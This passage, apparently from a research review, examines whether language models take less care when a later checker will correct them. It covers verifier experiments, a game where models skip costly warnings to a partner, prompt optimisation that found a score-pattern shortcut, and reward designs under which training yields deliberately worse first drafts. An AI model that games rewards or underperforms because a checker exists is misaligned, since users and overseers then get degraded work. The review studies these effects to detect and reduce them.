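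This resembles extreme loafing, though the paper says explicitly that the analogy is structural and that it is not claiming models loaf. It also finds that the models' answers are highly correlated, at 0.56 to 0.85, compared with 0.02 to 0.35 for people. Eight models that make the same mistakes add little to one another, regardless of how much effort goes into each answer.

### Telling a checker about a later repair

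Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, come closest to a test that changes only a single sentence. Their models checked work instead of producing it, but the same design would work equally well for a generator. Each model read a step-by-step solution to a maths problem and reported whether it contained an error. Human annotators had already marked the solutions as correct or incorrect, so an error reported in a correct solution was a false alarm.

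Most of the paper concerns models that have already completed an audit and a repair earlier in the conversation. An appendix covers models that are only told about a future task, in one sentence placed before the request. Depending on the version, the model was told that another model would use this audit to repair the solution, or that the model itself would repair it, either later or immediately. The immediate repair took place either regardless of what the audit found or only if the audit reported an error. Another version mentioned an unrelated future task, to test whether any mention of more work has an effect.

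Qwen3.6-27B's false-alarm rate was 2.8 to 3.2 points higher when the repair depended on finding an error than when it had to do the repair anyway, and this held under all five wordings of the audit request. In the conditional version, the model could have avoided the repair by reporting no error, as an employee might be tempted to do with a doubtful step. The conditional sentence mentions an error, which may have led the model to look for one.

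The effect on how well the models told correct solutions from incorrect ones depended on the model family. For the two Qwen models, 13 comparisons involving a stated future task showed a change that remained significant after statistical correction, and the models did worse in all 13. Ministral-3-14B had only one such change, which was an improvement.

The Qwen result is the best evidence here that a sentence about what happens next can make a model's current work worse. It doesn't show that the models were relying on the repair to catch their mistakes. The sentence didn't say that a repairer would notice a bad audit, and in several versions the repairer was the model itself. Mentioning a second task could also distract a model from the first.

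Models differ greatly in how much such a sentence affects them. Before their main tests, Mazaheri and Mazaheri told models that errors were rare and that reviewers were criticized more for false alarms than for missed errors. This lowered Ministral's false-alarm rate by 13.9 points and Qwen3.6-27B's by 4.1. Two Gemma models showed no detectable response to this sentence, to one urging strictness, or to a neutral restatement. Finding no effect in one model is therefore weak evidence that another model would show none.

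### Slackness, care or no response

The prediction of no response fits most of the accuracy figures, but it doesn't always hold. Changing the auditor's name shifted Gemini's accuracy by 19 points, and a sentence about future work made the Qwen models worse at checking. The average response can be near zero even when different models or different wordings produce opposite responses.

The form of GPT-OSS-20B's answers gives some support to the idea that the model imitates care. Under exam-like prompts, it wrote more and followed the required format more often, which is consistent with Ahmed and colleagues' suggestion that such cues accompany longer, more cautious text in training. The evidence that it also got more answers right is weak, so judging its care by the length of its reasoning would probably lead someone to overestimate the benefit of telling it that it was being watched.

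Imitated slackness has the least support, but it has also had the weakest test. Only Shehata and Li promised the model that someone else would correct its errors, and their lookup task was easy enough that most of the models scored close to 100%. A model can put less work into an easy task and still get it right, and the study doesn't report how much reasoning the models did. Slackness should be easier to see on problems near the limit of a model's ability, where skipping a step is more likely to lead to a wrong answer.

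A check that lowered a model's accuracy by a few points would rarely do more harm than good. Gemini's error rate on Multi-Challenge rose from 13% to 17% when one auditor was announced, so a real auditor would have had to catch only about a quarter of the errors to leave users better off than with no auditor. GPT-5.4's error rate rose from 2% to 75%, so the auditor would have had to catch more than 97% of its errors. That might still be feasible, because a reply with no ID is much easier to spot than a reply with the wrong ID.

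## Will a language model bear a cost to spare another agent an error?

Most of the prompts in the previous section told the model there would be a check but gave it nothing to gain or lose by it. Malenfant's Dialogue Moral Hazard Game assigns a number to every cost and reward, so it can show whether a model stops making an effort when most of the benefit goes to someone else.

### One episode of the game

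Two agents run by the same language model each own a case with four options. Each option has a visible score, and one option is unsafe, but the owner can't see which. The owner should pick the highest-scoring safe option. In Malenfant's example, agent 1's options score 13 (A), 8 (C), 6 (B) and 2 (D), and A is unsafe. Agent 2's options score 11 (C), 10 (A), 7 (D) and 5 (B), and C is unsafe.

Agent 1 first chooses between two actions. It can answer an easy question about the visible scores, such as which is lowest, and keep a local reward of 0.35. Or it can do what Malenfant calls querying, where it gives up that reward and loses another 0.10 to learn that C is unsafe in agent 2's case. Agent 1 learns nothing about its own case from the query. Agent 2 faces the same choice with the roles reversed.

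An agent that has queried may post a warning, and then each agent picks an option in its own case. A correct pick earns that agent 0.15. If both agents are correct, each receives another 0.50.

If both agents query and warn each other, agent 1 picks C, agent 2 picks A, and each earns 0.15 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.55. The table shows what one agent earns in each situation, assuming that an agent without a warning picks wrongly.

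| | Partner queries | Partner keeps local reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent queries | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Agent keeps local reward | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Both agents do best if both query, but an agent that queries gains only 0.05 if its partner also queries and loses 0.45 if the partner doesn't. Querying is therefore worthwhile only if the partner is more than 90% likely to query. An agent may keep its local reward because it doubts that its partner will query, so we can't conclude from that choice that it is indifferent to the partner's error.

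### When the partner is certain to cooperate

Malenfant removed this doubt in the private-share test by scripting the partner to query every time. The team reward now totalled 1, and Malenfant varied the tested agent's share of it, α, along with the cost of a query, k. The agent earns its own 0.15 either way because its partner always warns it. Querying therefore pays 0.15 + α − k, and keeping the local reward pays 0.15 + 0.35. The agent gains by querying only if

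α > 0.35 + k.

With a query cost of 0.10, a self-interested agent queries only if its share of the team reward is above 0.45. At a share of 0.40, querying yields 0.45 and the local reward is 0.50, so the agent takes the local reward. It gains 0.05, while its partner makes an unsafe choice and loses 0.75 (0.15 for a correct pick and 0.60 from the team reward). At a share of 0.50, querying yields 0.55, which exceeds the local reward of 0.50, so the agent queries.

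Querying is worthwhile for the pair in both cases because it adds 1.15 to their joint earnings and costs 0.45, including the lost local reward. The test thus reproduces the gap in Holmström's theory between effort that benefits a team and effort that benefits the member who makes it.

Malenfant tested five models on 67 combinations of share and cost, with 45 decisions for each. Malenfant also used separate questions to check whether the models could tell which action had the higher payoff, and every model answered at least 99.7% of these correctly.

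| Model | Queries when querying paid less | Queries just below the boundary | Queries at a tie | Queries when querying paid more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.3% | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70.2% | 66.9% | 79.3% | 99.5% |
| Fable 5 | 97.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

Malenfant also estimated the share at which each model would query half the time. The estimates differed from the predicted boundary by an average of 0.013 for Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron and 0.030 for Opus. These errors are smaller than the 0.05 steps between the shares tested near the boundary. For Sol and Nemotron, they mostly reflect what the models did at an exact tie, where Sol usually queried, making its estimate slightly too low, and Nemotron rarely did, making its estimate slightly too high. Muse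 and Fable queried more than half the time in every combination, so they had no boundary to estimate.

Opus's small error is misleading. It queried in 60 of 405 decisions (15%) just below the boundary, but in 586 of 990 (59%) further below, where it gave up more by querying. It was more willing to make a large sacrifice than a small one. One possible reason is that Opus's share was often smaller when the sacrifice was large, which left its partner with more to lose, but Malenfant didn't test this.

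Fable almost always queried, even though it would earn less by doing so. One of its stated reasons was, "I will not trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain." In other cases it described the gain as synthetic, so we can't assume that it would give up something of real value.

The prompt also told the models to pursue their own payoff and asked for a one-line reason that included a payoff check and a safety or format check. Sol and Nemotron may have let their partner make an error because they were following instructions. Fable seems to have overridden the same instructions. The test shows that some models' behaviour depends on who bears a cost, but it doesn't show what they would do without being told to pursue their own payoff.

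### When both agents choose for themselves

In the full game, Malenfant raised the query cost from 0 to 0.40 while both agents made their own choices. Each figure below comes from 45 episodes.

| Query cost | Sol's query rate | Opus's query rate | Fable's query rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00 | 100% | 100% | 55.6% |
| 0.10 | 98.9% | 90.0% | 26.7% |
| 0.15 | 98.9% | 86.7% | 5.6% |
| 0.20 | 77.8% | 53.3% | 1.1% |
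| 0.30 | 70.0% | 45.6% | 1.1% |
| 0.40 | 4.4% | 13.3% | 0% |

When querying costs more than 0.15, an agent earns more by keeping its local reward, even if its partner is certain to query. When it costs more than 0.30, the two agents together earn more if neither queries. Sol's query rate fell from 98.9% at a cost of 0.15 to 4.4% at 0.40, with most of the drop coming after 0.30. Sol therefore seems to have given considerable weight to the pair's combined earnings.

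This result differs from that of the private-share test, even though the payoffs in the two experiments are the same at a cost of 0.20 and an equal share. Sol never queried in the private-share test, where its partner was certain to cooperate, but queried 77.8% of the time in the full game, where its partner might not cooperate. The difference is most likely because the private-share prompt emphasised the agent's own payoff. If so, a few words about the goal affected Sol's behaviour more than the payoffs did.

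Fable changed in the opposite direction. It almost always queried for a scripted partner, but in the full game it queried in only about a quarter of cases at a query cost of 0.10, and its teams never succeeded at any query cost. The scripted test made it clear that failing to query would lead to an unsafe choice, while the full game left it unclear whether the partner needed the warning or would use it. Fable's near-perfect record in the scripted test therefore doesn't show that it is generally willing to protect other agents.

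A model's query rate can also fall because the model fails to follow the game's format. Muse's rate fell from 76.7% to 3.3% as the cost rose, but it never earned the local reward instead. The share of its agents that gave valid responses throughout an episode fell from 72.2% to 3.3%, and Malenfant's scoring counts a missing action as a decision not to query. Judged only by its query rate, Muse would seem to be avoiding effort. Other models queried but rarely helped the other agent. The small model Gemma-2-2B queried in 77.8% of its opportunities, but only 9.2% of opportunities ended with the other agent receiving a correct warning and choosing correctly.

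Opus's query rate fell from 90% in groups of two to 14.7% in groups of ten, while Sol's fell only to 96%. Opus's decline resembles social loafing, but it could also be rational for a self-interested agent, because the team reward depends on every agent choosing correctly. In a group of ten, querying benefits an agent only if each of the others is at least about 98.8% likely to query, compared with 90% for a single partner.

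Making each person's work identifiable reduced loafing among people monitoring automated systems. Malenfant tested a similar change on 13 open-weight models by showing who had written each warning. The average query rate fell by only 0.2 percentage points, and no individual effect remained significant after correction for multiple tests. But with only two agents, an informed warning could have only one author, so hiding the name concealed very little. Ten of the models also never achieved a team success, with or without names, so the experiment is a poor test of whether identifiability matters to models that can play the game.

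### A shortcut that made querying unnecessary

In the standard version of the game, the highest-scoring option is always the unsafe one. Nobody tells the agents this, but an agent that works it out can pick the second-highest option without a warning. It can then also keep its local reward, earning 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 1.00, almost twice what it earns by querying.

Malenfant used GEPA, an automatic method in which a model reads records of past episodes and rewrites the prompt to improve the score. GEPA produced three prompts for Muse in separate runs, and all three contained this shortcut. Muse then succeeded in every episode and almost never queried.

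Malenfant then kept the prompts fixed and changed how the unsafe option ranked by score. In one version it was equally likely to have any rank, and in another it always scored lowest.

| Muse's team success | Highest-scoring option unsafe | Any option equally likely to be unsafe | Lowest-scoring option unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original prompt | 22.2% | 89.1% | 100% |
| GEPA prompts | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |
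| CREDIT prompts | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The zero overstates how badly Muse did. When the lowest-scoring option was unsafe, Muse never picked it, but it kept rejecting the best option, even though that option was now safe. This shortcut of rejecting the best option was more dangerous when any option could be unsafe, and Muse then made an unsafe choice 25% of the time.

The figures for the original prompt are less reliable as a baseline. The 22.2% comes from the main experiment, but the other two come from a separate set of runs in which Muse queried in about 86% of cases instead of 51.1%. An agent can't see which version it is playing before it queries, so the difference probably comes from how Malenfant set up the runs. Some of GEPA's apparent improvement may reflect a weak starting point. This doesn't affect the evidence for the shortcut, because the optimised prompts were the same when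 their success collapsed.

With Opus, GEPA found three prompts that reached 100% success in the standard game. One made Opus query every time, and Opus still succeeded in every episode after the pattern changed. The other two led it to use the shortcut, and they failed in the same way as Muse's prompts. Success in the standard game alone was therefore not enough to distinguish the two strategies.

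CREDIT is Malenfant's method for avoiding such shortcuts. It runs each visible case with the unsafe options in four arrangements, so no rule based only on the scores can solve all four. It gives credit for a query only if querying improves the result, after costs, in every arrangement. With the resulting prompts, Muse and Opus queried every time and succeeded in all three versions of the game.

Those prompts also made the models query when they didn't need to. When the lowest-scoring option was unsafe, an agent could succeed by picking the highest score. In that version, querying improved the result in only 7.3% of Muse's opportunities and none of Opus's. CREDIT restored querying, but the models didn't learn to recognise when it was worthwhile.

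This part of the study isn't clear evidence of moral hazard, which requires an agent to skip effort that would still help someone else. In the standard game, the shortcut made the query unnecessary. The harm came later, when the pattern changed and the agents kept skipping queries that had become useful.

### What is missing from the game

A drafting model in a pipeline usually faces a less explicit choice. Its prompt rarely states the consequences of an error or who will bear them, and taking care isn't a named action it can select. Malenfant's agents also exert effort by gathering information for someone else, whereas a drafting model has to look for mistakes in its own work.

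Most importantly, no later check catches an agent's errors in Malenfant's study. Malenfant varied how much an agent gains when its partner avoids an error, which is similar to varying L in the earlier model. The results for Sol and Nemotron support one step in the moral hazard argument, that a generator takes less care because it has less to lose. They don't show that a check would lower a model's estimate of what it has to lose.

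The game could be extended to test this. Suppose the agent knew that an auditor would correct its partner's wrong choice with probability q, after which the team would receive its reward as usual. Without a query, the team would still succeed with probability q, so querying would raise the chance of success by only 1 − q. The condition for querying would become

α(1 − q) > 0.35 + k.

At a query cost of 0.10, an auditor who corrected 40% of wrong choices would raise the share required to make querying worthwhile from 0.45 to 0.75. If the auditor corrected more than 55%, querying wouldn't be worthwhile at any share. Sol and Nemotron would probably respond to this change if the prompt spelled out the payoffs and told them to pursue their own. Fable might continue to query, or it might stop on the grounds that its partner no longer needed the warning.

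As of October 2026, Malenfant's game appears to have no independent replication or published reply. The closest related experiment that Malenfant cites is *The AI Agent's Dilemma* (2025) by Kirshner, Pan and Wu, in which some language models chose contracts and others chose how much costly effort to make. By Malenfant's account, the models preferred enforceable incentives to arrangements based on trust, and they behaved more as economic theory predicts when they deliberated more. That fits Sol's and Nemotron's results in the private-share test, but Fable understood the payoffs just as well and did the opposite.

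## Can training teach a model to leave its errors for correction?

Malenfant's prompts stated the models' payoffs, but training can make a model's drafts less careful even when no prompt mentions payoffs or a check. Suppose a model answers a question and then revises its answer, and a developer scores both versions. In reinforcement learning, the developer repeats this many times and adjusts the model so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely. If a wrong answer followed by a right one gets more reward than two right answers, training will push the model towards wrong first answers. This can happen because the reward comes after both answers and the adjustment can apply to both.

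### What a right first answer is worth

Let r1 be the score of the first answer and r2 the score of the revision, each 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The **keep rate**, s, is the chance that a right first answer stays right after revision. The **repair rate**, f, is the chance that revision makes a wrong first answer right. So the average r2 is s after a right first answer and f after a wrong one.

A developer who cares only about the final answer will use r2 as the reward. Getting the first answer right then raises the expected reward by s − f. This difference has the same role as D in the earlier cost model. A higher repair rate lowers it, just as a better check lowered D at C = 0.

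A developer who wants the model to get better at correcting itself might reward the improvement, r2 − r1. A right first answer then earns s − 1 on average and a wrong one earns f, so being right first changes the average reward by s − f − 1. This change is never positive, because s is at most 1 and f is at least 0.

Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, proposed a compromise as part of a training method called CoCoS. Their reward adds back a share γ of the first score:

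(r2 − r1) + γr1 = r2 − (1 − γ)r1.

At γ = 0 this rewards only improvement, and at γ = 1 it rewards only the final answer. Getting the first answer right is worth s − f − (1 − γ).

The rates in this table are invented for illustration, with a keep rate of 0.95 throughout.

| Reward | Value of a right first answer | Weak corrector, f = 0.10 | Strong corrector, f = 0.60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final answer only | s − f | 0.85 | 0.35 |
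| Improvement only | s − f − 1 | −0.15 | −0.65 |
| CoCoS, γ = 0.5 | s − f − 0.5 | 0.35 | −0.15 |

With the stronger corrector, the value in every row is 0.5 lower. The final-answer reward is still higher for a right first answer than for a wrong one, but the gap is less than half as large. The CoCoS reward is higher for a wrong first answer when f exceeds 0.45.

Training can teach a model to leave its errors for correction because, with γ = 0.5, two right answers earn a reward of 0.5, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1. A model that could repair every error would therefore earn the most by always getting its first answer wrong. When the repair rate is only 10%, most first errors stay wrong and earn nothing, so a right first answer earns more on average. Two right answers would earn more than a repaired error only if γ were above 1.

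A final-answer reward can also produce careless drafts if extra care is penalised. Suppose an extra step of checking makes the first answer right 4 percentage points more often, and a length penalty subtracts 0.02 for the tokens it uses. With the weak corrector, the step adds 0.04 × 0.85 = 0.034 to the expected score before the penalty, so training favours keeping it. With the strong corrector, it adds only 0.014, which is less than the penalty, so training favours dropping it, and this lowers final accuracy by 1.4 points.

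### When only the final answer counts

Rewarding only the final answer has tended to improve first answers and weaken correction. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition maths problems. Both attempts became more accurate during training, but the gap between them did not grow. The model soon learned to leave most of its first answers unchanged.

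Kumar and colleagues point out that a model can earn the same reward on its training problems by learning to correct itself or by learning to answer well on the first attempt and change nothing. Their accuracy figures suggest why training would favor the second. Before training, the model got 52.6% of 500 test problems right on the first attempt but only 41.4% after revision. It kept about 70% of its right answers and corrected about 10% of its wrong ones. From that starting point, final accuracy rises by 0.60 points for each one-point gain in first-attempt accuracy, 0.53 for each one-point gain in the share of right answers kept, and 0.47 for each one-point gain in the share of wrong answers corrected.

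As the model stops changing its answers, s approaches 1 and f approaches 0, so a right first answer becomes worth nearly the full reward. The incentive to draft carefully therefore gets stronger as the model corrects less. This is the reverse of the moral hazard argument, though the second step then does very little.

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern inside single responses. Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep examining it before giving their final output. The researchers used another language model to locate each candidate answer in the reasoning of eight such models. Human judges accepted 94% of the 426 extractions they examined. More than 90% of the later reflection only confirmed the previous answer. Reflection after the first candidate answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

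They then compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, first-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points and the contribution from later reflection by 0.1. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points. This type of training typically rewards a model when a program confirms its answer, so the results fit the prediction for a final-answer reward and a weak corrector. They don't show what would happen with a corrector that repaired most errors, since none of these models had one.

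### Rewarding correction without rewarding a bad start

Kumar and colleagues developed a two-stage training method called SCoRe to make a model's second attempt improve on its first. The first stage rewards a correct second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift far from those of the original model. The penalty is meant to separate the two attempts, because a model that is free to improve its first answer may simply copy it into the second. If the model has to keep making its old mistakes, it can earn more reward only by learning to correct them.

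The second stage drops this strict penalty and rewards both answers. It also gives the second attempt a bonus of α(r2 − r1), and Kumar and colleagues set α to 10. With such a large bonus for improvement, one might expect the first answers to deteriorate. Adding up all the rewards gives

r1 + r2 + 10(r2 − r1) = 11r2 − 9r1,

so if both attempts shared this total, being right first would be worth 11(s − f) − 9. With the illustrative rates above, that is 0.35 for the weak corrector and −5.15 for the strong one.

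However, Kumar and colleagues trained the first answer only on its own reward, r1, and the second only on r2 plus the bonus. A correct first answer therefore earned a reward of 1, whatever the repair rate. Their results on the 500 maths problems show no sign that the bonus made first answers worse.

| Training | First answer right | Final answer right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% |
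| One attempt only | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| SCoRe without the improvement bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |

The second and fourth rows come closest to a direct comparison of a generator trained without a correction step and one trained with it. The SCoRe model's first answers were 1.8 points less accurate, a difference of nine problems out of 500 that could easily be chance. Even if the difference is real, the SCoRe model's final answers were more accurate than the other model's answers at either attempt.

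Kumar and colleagues also trained an older model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, to write code. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, its first-attempt accuracy was 53.7% before SCoRe and 52.4% after, a difference of two problems. The improvement appeared only in its final accuracy, which rose from 56.7% to 64.6%, or by 13 problems.

### What CoCoS found in small models

SCoRe failed when Cho and colleagues tried it on models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the penalty on the first answer grew uncontrollably during training and the reward fell to zero.

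They trace the failure to small models' tendency to repeat their answers. When Qwen's second answer was wrong, it was almost identical to the first in 93% of cases, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. SCoRe trains a model to change its second answer while keeping its first the same, and a model that produces nearly the same text both times can't do both.

To test this explanation, Cho and colleagues trained a version of Qwen to give two different answers, using its own first attempts paired with corrections from Gemini. That version did not collapse, and neither did the original Qwen when they removed the penalty. But they had also deliberately overtrained the modified version on the same programming problems, so it may have avoided collapse because those problems were easier for it. A small Llama model eventually collapsed even without the penalty. They suspect this was due to the all-or-nothing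 scoring, which gives a weak model very few successes to learn from.

CoCoS therefore drops the penalty and relies on γ to protect the first answer. It also gives partial credit, scoring each answer by the share of unit tests that it passes. Unlike SCoRe, it applies the combined reward to both attempts, so the formula s − f − (1 − γ) describes the incentive on the first answer. (With partial credit the formula is only approximate. Passing more tests at first helps if it raises the final score by more than 1 − γ times as much.)

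Cho and colleagues compared learning curves, which track the rewards during training, for several values of γ:

- At γ = 0, training widened the gap between the two scores, often by lowering the first one.
- At γ = 1, the two answers became closely tied together and the model failed to learn to correct itself, as in Kumar and colleagues' experiment with a final-answer reward.
- At γ = 2, the reward is r1 + r2, which favours two right answers over a repaired error. Training became unstable, and Cho and colleagues suggest that the model could not tell which attempt had earned the reward.

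Cho and colleagues chose γ = 0.5 by trial. The result at γ = 0 is the clearest evidence that a correction step can teach a model to produce worse drafts. They describe the model as deliberately lowering its first score, but the reward explains the drop without any such intention. The first prompt contains a programming task and the tests the code must pass, with no mention of a later revision. But they report test accuracies only for models trained at γ = 0.5, so it is unclear how far the first answers fell on new problems at γ = 0.

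The next table compares CoCoS with Turn-RL, a variant in which Cho and colleagues generated the first answers beforehand and trained the model only to revise them. The models trained on part of MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, but not on ODEX, a different set of coding problems. Each cell gives first-attempt accuracy, then final accuracy.

| Test and model | Before reinforcement learning | Turn-RL | CoCoS |
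| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MBPP, Qwen | 9.0% / 10.2% | 46.4% / 48.6% | 45.0% / 54.2% |
| MBPP, Llama | 10.4% / 11.0% | 16.6% / 16.4% | 57.2% / 59.4% |
| MBPP, DeepSeek | 16.6% / 20.2% | 36.4% / 55.4% | 48.2% / 60.4% |
| ODEX, Qwen | 21.2% / 20.5% | 10.9% / 24.6% | 23.0% / 28.9% |
| ODEX, Llama | 13.2% / 12.8% | 19.8% / 21.9% | 23.2% / 25.1% |
| ODEX, DeepSeek | 27.3% / 27.6% | 23.6% / 30.5% | 26.2% / 31.4% |

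First answers improved under CoCoS in five of these six rows, and the one decline was about five problems out of 439. But the MBPP gains look larger than they are. Before reinforcement learning, Cho and colleagues trained each model on another dataset to produce code that a program could read. Qwen then scored 9.0% without worked examples in its prompt. The original Qwen had scored 43.8% with three examples, only 1.2 points below Qwen's first-attempt accuracy after CoCoS. Llama improved substantially, from 27.6% to 57.2%.

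The trained models were still weak at correcting errors. On MBPP, the published figures imply that Qwen kept 96% of its right answers and repaired 20% of its wrong ones. At those rates, a right first answer earns on average 0.26 more than a wrong one under the CoCoS reward, but 0.24 less under the improvement reward. The CoCoS advantage is 0.23 for DeepSeek and 0.39 for Llama. So γ = 0.5 was high enough to favor right first answers in these models, but it might not be for a model that repaired half of its errors. In general, γ has to exceed the repair rate plus the chance that revision spoils a right answer. If a model gets better at repairing errors during training, a γ chosen early could be too low by the end.

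Turn-RL shows that first answers can also get worse simply because training ignores them. On ODEX, Qwen's first-attempt accuracy fell by almost half, while its final accuracy rose by about four points. Training never adjusted the model on its first attempts, so the reward did not favour bad ones. But the same model writes both answers, and changes that helped it revise evidently made its first answers worse. Llama's first answers improved on the same test, so the effect was not consistent.

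### Credit for separate parts of an answer

SCoRe protects the first answer by rewarding each attempt separately. Researchers have since assigned credit more finely, mostly to improve reasoning rather than to prevent careless drafts.

*ScRPO* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) alternates between two kinds of training on maths problems. In the first, the model answers once and earns a reward if it is right. The method saves some of the wrong answers and, after every five rounds, shows them to the model again for the second kind of training. The model then has to analyse what went wrong and write a corrected solution. A right correction earns a reward, but training applies that reward only to the text of the analysis.

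Under this arrangement, the first answer never benefits from a later repair, so being right first is again worth 1. For their 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate at repairing saved errors rose from 15.2% to a peak of 31.9%. Average accuracy on five maths tests reached 77.8%, compared with 74.6% for the original model and 76.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Repair improved with no apparent loss of accuracy in ordinary answers, as one would expect if credit for repairs did not reach the first answer.

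Dividing an answer into segments does not automatically teach a model to leave its errors for correction. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) split a model's reasoning wherever it commits to an answer. Their method, DASH, rewards segments that lead to a right answer and penalises those that lead to a wrong one. If the model finds the right answer and then switches to a wrong one, DASH mainly penalises the reasoning that led to the switch, whereas ordinary training would penalise the whole response.

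Lee and colleagues describe a different reward for the reasoning before the first answer. It earns the usual positive credit if the response ends with the right answer, a little credit if the model reached the right answer and then lost it, and none if the model was never right. This reasoning therefore earns as much credit when the model corrects a wrong first answer as when it gets the first answer right and keeps it. Getting the first answer right is worth roughly s − f, as with a final-answer reward, so a strong ability to correct errors would still weaken the incentive to reason carefully at the start.

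Lee and colleagues designed DASH to stop models from overthinking, and it helped modestly with that. Average accuracy on four maths tests rose from 56.95% to 57.48% when they added DASH to one training method, and from 58.13% to 59.45% when they added it to another. With each method, accuracy fell on one of the four tests.

### When generator and corrector are separate models

The same arithmetic applies if one model writes the draft, another corrects it, and a developer trains both on whether the final answer is right. A right draft raises the generator's expected reward by s − f, where s is the chance that the final answer is right after a right draft and f is the chance after a wrong one. Suppose the corrector becomes so capable that it ignores the draft and solves each problem afresh. Then s equals f, and training no longer gives the generator any reason to be accurate. If training also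 penalizes each token, the generator maximizes its reward by writing an empty draft.

The corrector can become inactive instead. If 90% of drafts are right, raising the corrector's repair rate by 10 points improves final accuracy by only one point, because only 10% of drafts need repair. With the weak corrector from the earlier table, raising draft accuracy by 10 points would improve final accuracy by 8.5 points. Training then mostly improves the generator, and as its drafts get better, the corrector has fewer errors to learn from. Kumar and colleagues saw something similar within a single model, when its second attempt stopped changing the first.

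A developer could keep the generator active by rewarding it for the accuracy of its own draft. This is worth doing if someone may later use the drafts without the corrector, or replace the corrector with a cheaper one. If the corrector solves every problem alone and will stay in place, the developer might do better to remove the generator.

### Learning from examples that contain errors

Developers also train models to imitate worked examples, without rewarding each attempt. If the examples contain mistakes followed by corrections, a model could learn to make the mistakes as well as the corrections.

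Kang and colleagues tested whether extra reflection in training examples makes first answers worse. They cut off long solutions to maths problems after the first, second or a later candidate answer, up to the sixth. They then trained two models on each version, with the same total number of tokens. Training on six-answer solutions made models 4.05 points more accurate than training on one-answer solutions. First answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later corrections for only 0.3. The models wrote thousands of extra tokens of reflection, but they used about as many tokens as before to reach the first answer.

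These solutions gave the models little opportunity to learn carelessness, because each one led to the right answer even when Kang and colleagues cut it off at the first candidate answer. In a further experiment, they varied the share of training solutions in which a right answer followed a wrong one, from none to all. These examples of corrected mistakes seem to have neither harmed nor helped the models. Final accuracy went from 26.9% to 26.6% in one model and was 44.1% at both extremes in the other, and neither model became better at repairing errors.

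Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found a much larger benefit when they included corrected errors from the start of training. They generated arithmetic word problems with a program, so they could insert mistakes at a chosen rate. Before a step in a solution, the program sometimes inserted the name of a quantity that the model could not yet calculate, then a marker meaning "go back", and then a correct step.

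On the hardest problems in one set, a model trained on perfect solutions got 78% right, while a model trained with a 50% chance of a mistake before each step got 94% right. The second model did better even though it saw fewer problems, because Ye and colleagues gave both models the same number of training tokens and the mistakes used up some of them. Light fine-tuning of a finished model did not reproduce the gain. Full fine-tuning did, but it needed about as much training as starting again. This may be why Kang and colleagues saw no benefit from roughly 6,000 examples.

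The models mostly did not copy the mistakes. When trained on data with a 20% error rate, they made fewer than 0.3 false starts per problem. Ye and colleagues explain that a correct step can still be the most likely continuation even when errors are common. Suppose half of the steps in the data begin with an error, and at some point there are two correct ways to continue and eight wrong ones. Each correct continuation then has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that usually picks the most likely text will rarely go wrong.

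At the 50% error rate, however, the models made between two and four false starts per problem and gave better final answers, as a generator might if it left its errors for correction. Ye and colleagues could reduce the false starts by masking the mistakes, which means that the model reads them during training but does not learn to produce them. Average accuracy across all their tests was 97.7% with masking and 97.5% without, so the model did not need to make the extra errors to benefit from seeing mistakes corrected.

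## How can a pipeline's builder detect the effect and reduce it?

In the earlier worked example, a check that caught 80% of errors left users no better off when the generator was not penalized for caught errors. The table shows this case for a month with 10,000 items.

| 10,000 items | First-pass errors | Caught | Escaped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Check, same care | 100 | 80 | 20 |
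| Check, less care | 500 | 400 | 100 |

A builder can't tell the last row from the first by the final error rate alone, even though the checker is making five times as many repairs as it would if the drafts had stayed the same. The checker's log alone can also mislead, because 400 catches may look like a great success.

The log does set a minimum for the first-pass error rate. If the check finds 400 real errors in 10,000 drafts, at least 4% of the drafts were wrong. To estimate how many errors the check missed, someone has to grade a large random sample of the items it approved. About 1% of the 9,600 approved items contain an error, so grading 1,000 of them would turn up about ten. Finding ten would be consistent with 46 to 176 missed errors in the month, and so with a catch rate between 69% and 90%.

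### A randomised test

A builder can test for moral hazard by changing only what the generator expects about later checking, then saving the first drafts and scoring them blind with an answer key, hidden tests or independent graders. The checker's own verdicts are unsuitable for scoring, because a draft would count as correct whenever the checker missed its errors.

Each task goes to the generator under four conditions, in random order:

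| Condition | Sentence in the prompt |
| --- | --- |
| No mention | A neutral remark of similar length |
| Check | An editor will correct any mistakes |
| Check with a penalty | An editor will correct any mistakes, and each one will lower your score |
| Random check | An editor will correct any mistakes in one answer out of ten |

If the generator relies on the editor, accuracy should be lowest in the second condition. It should recover when mistakes carry a penalty, and fall only slightly when the editor checks one answer in ten. If the second and third conditions both produce better answers than the first, the generator is probably imitating the care people take when they expect to be examined.

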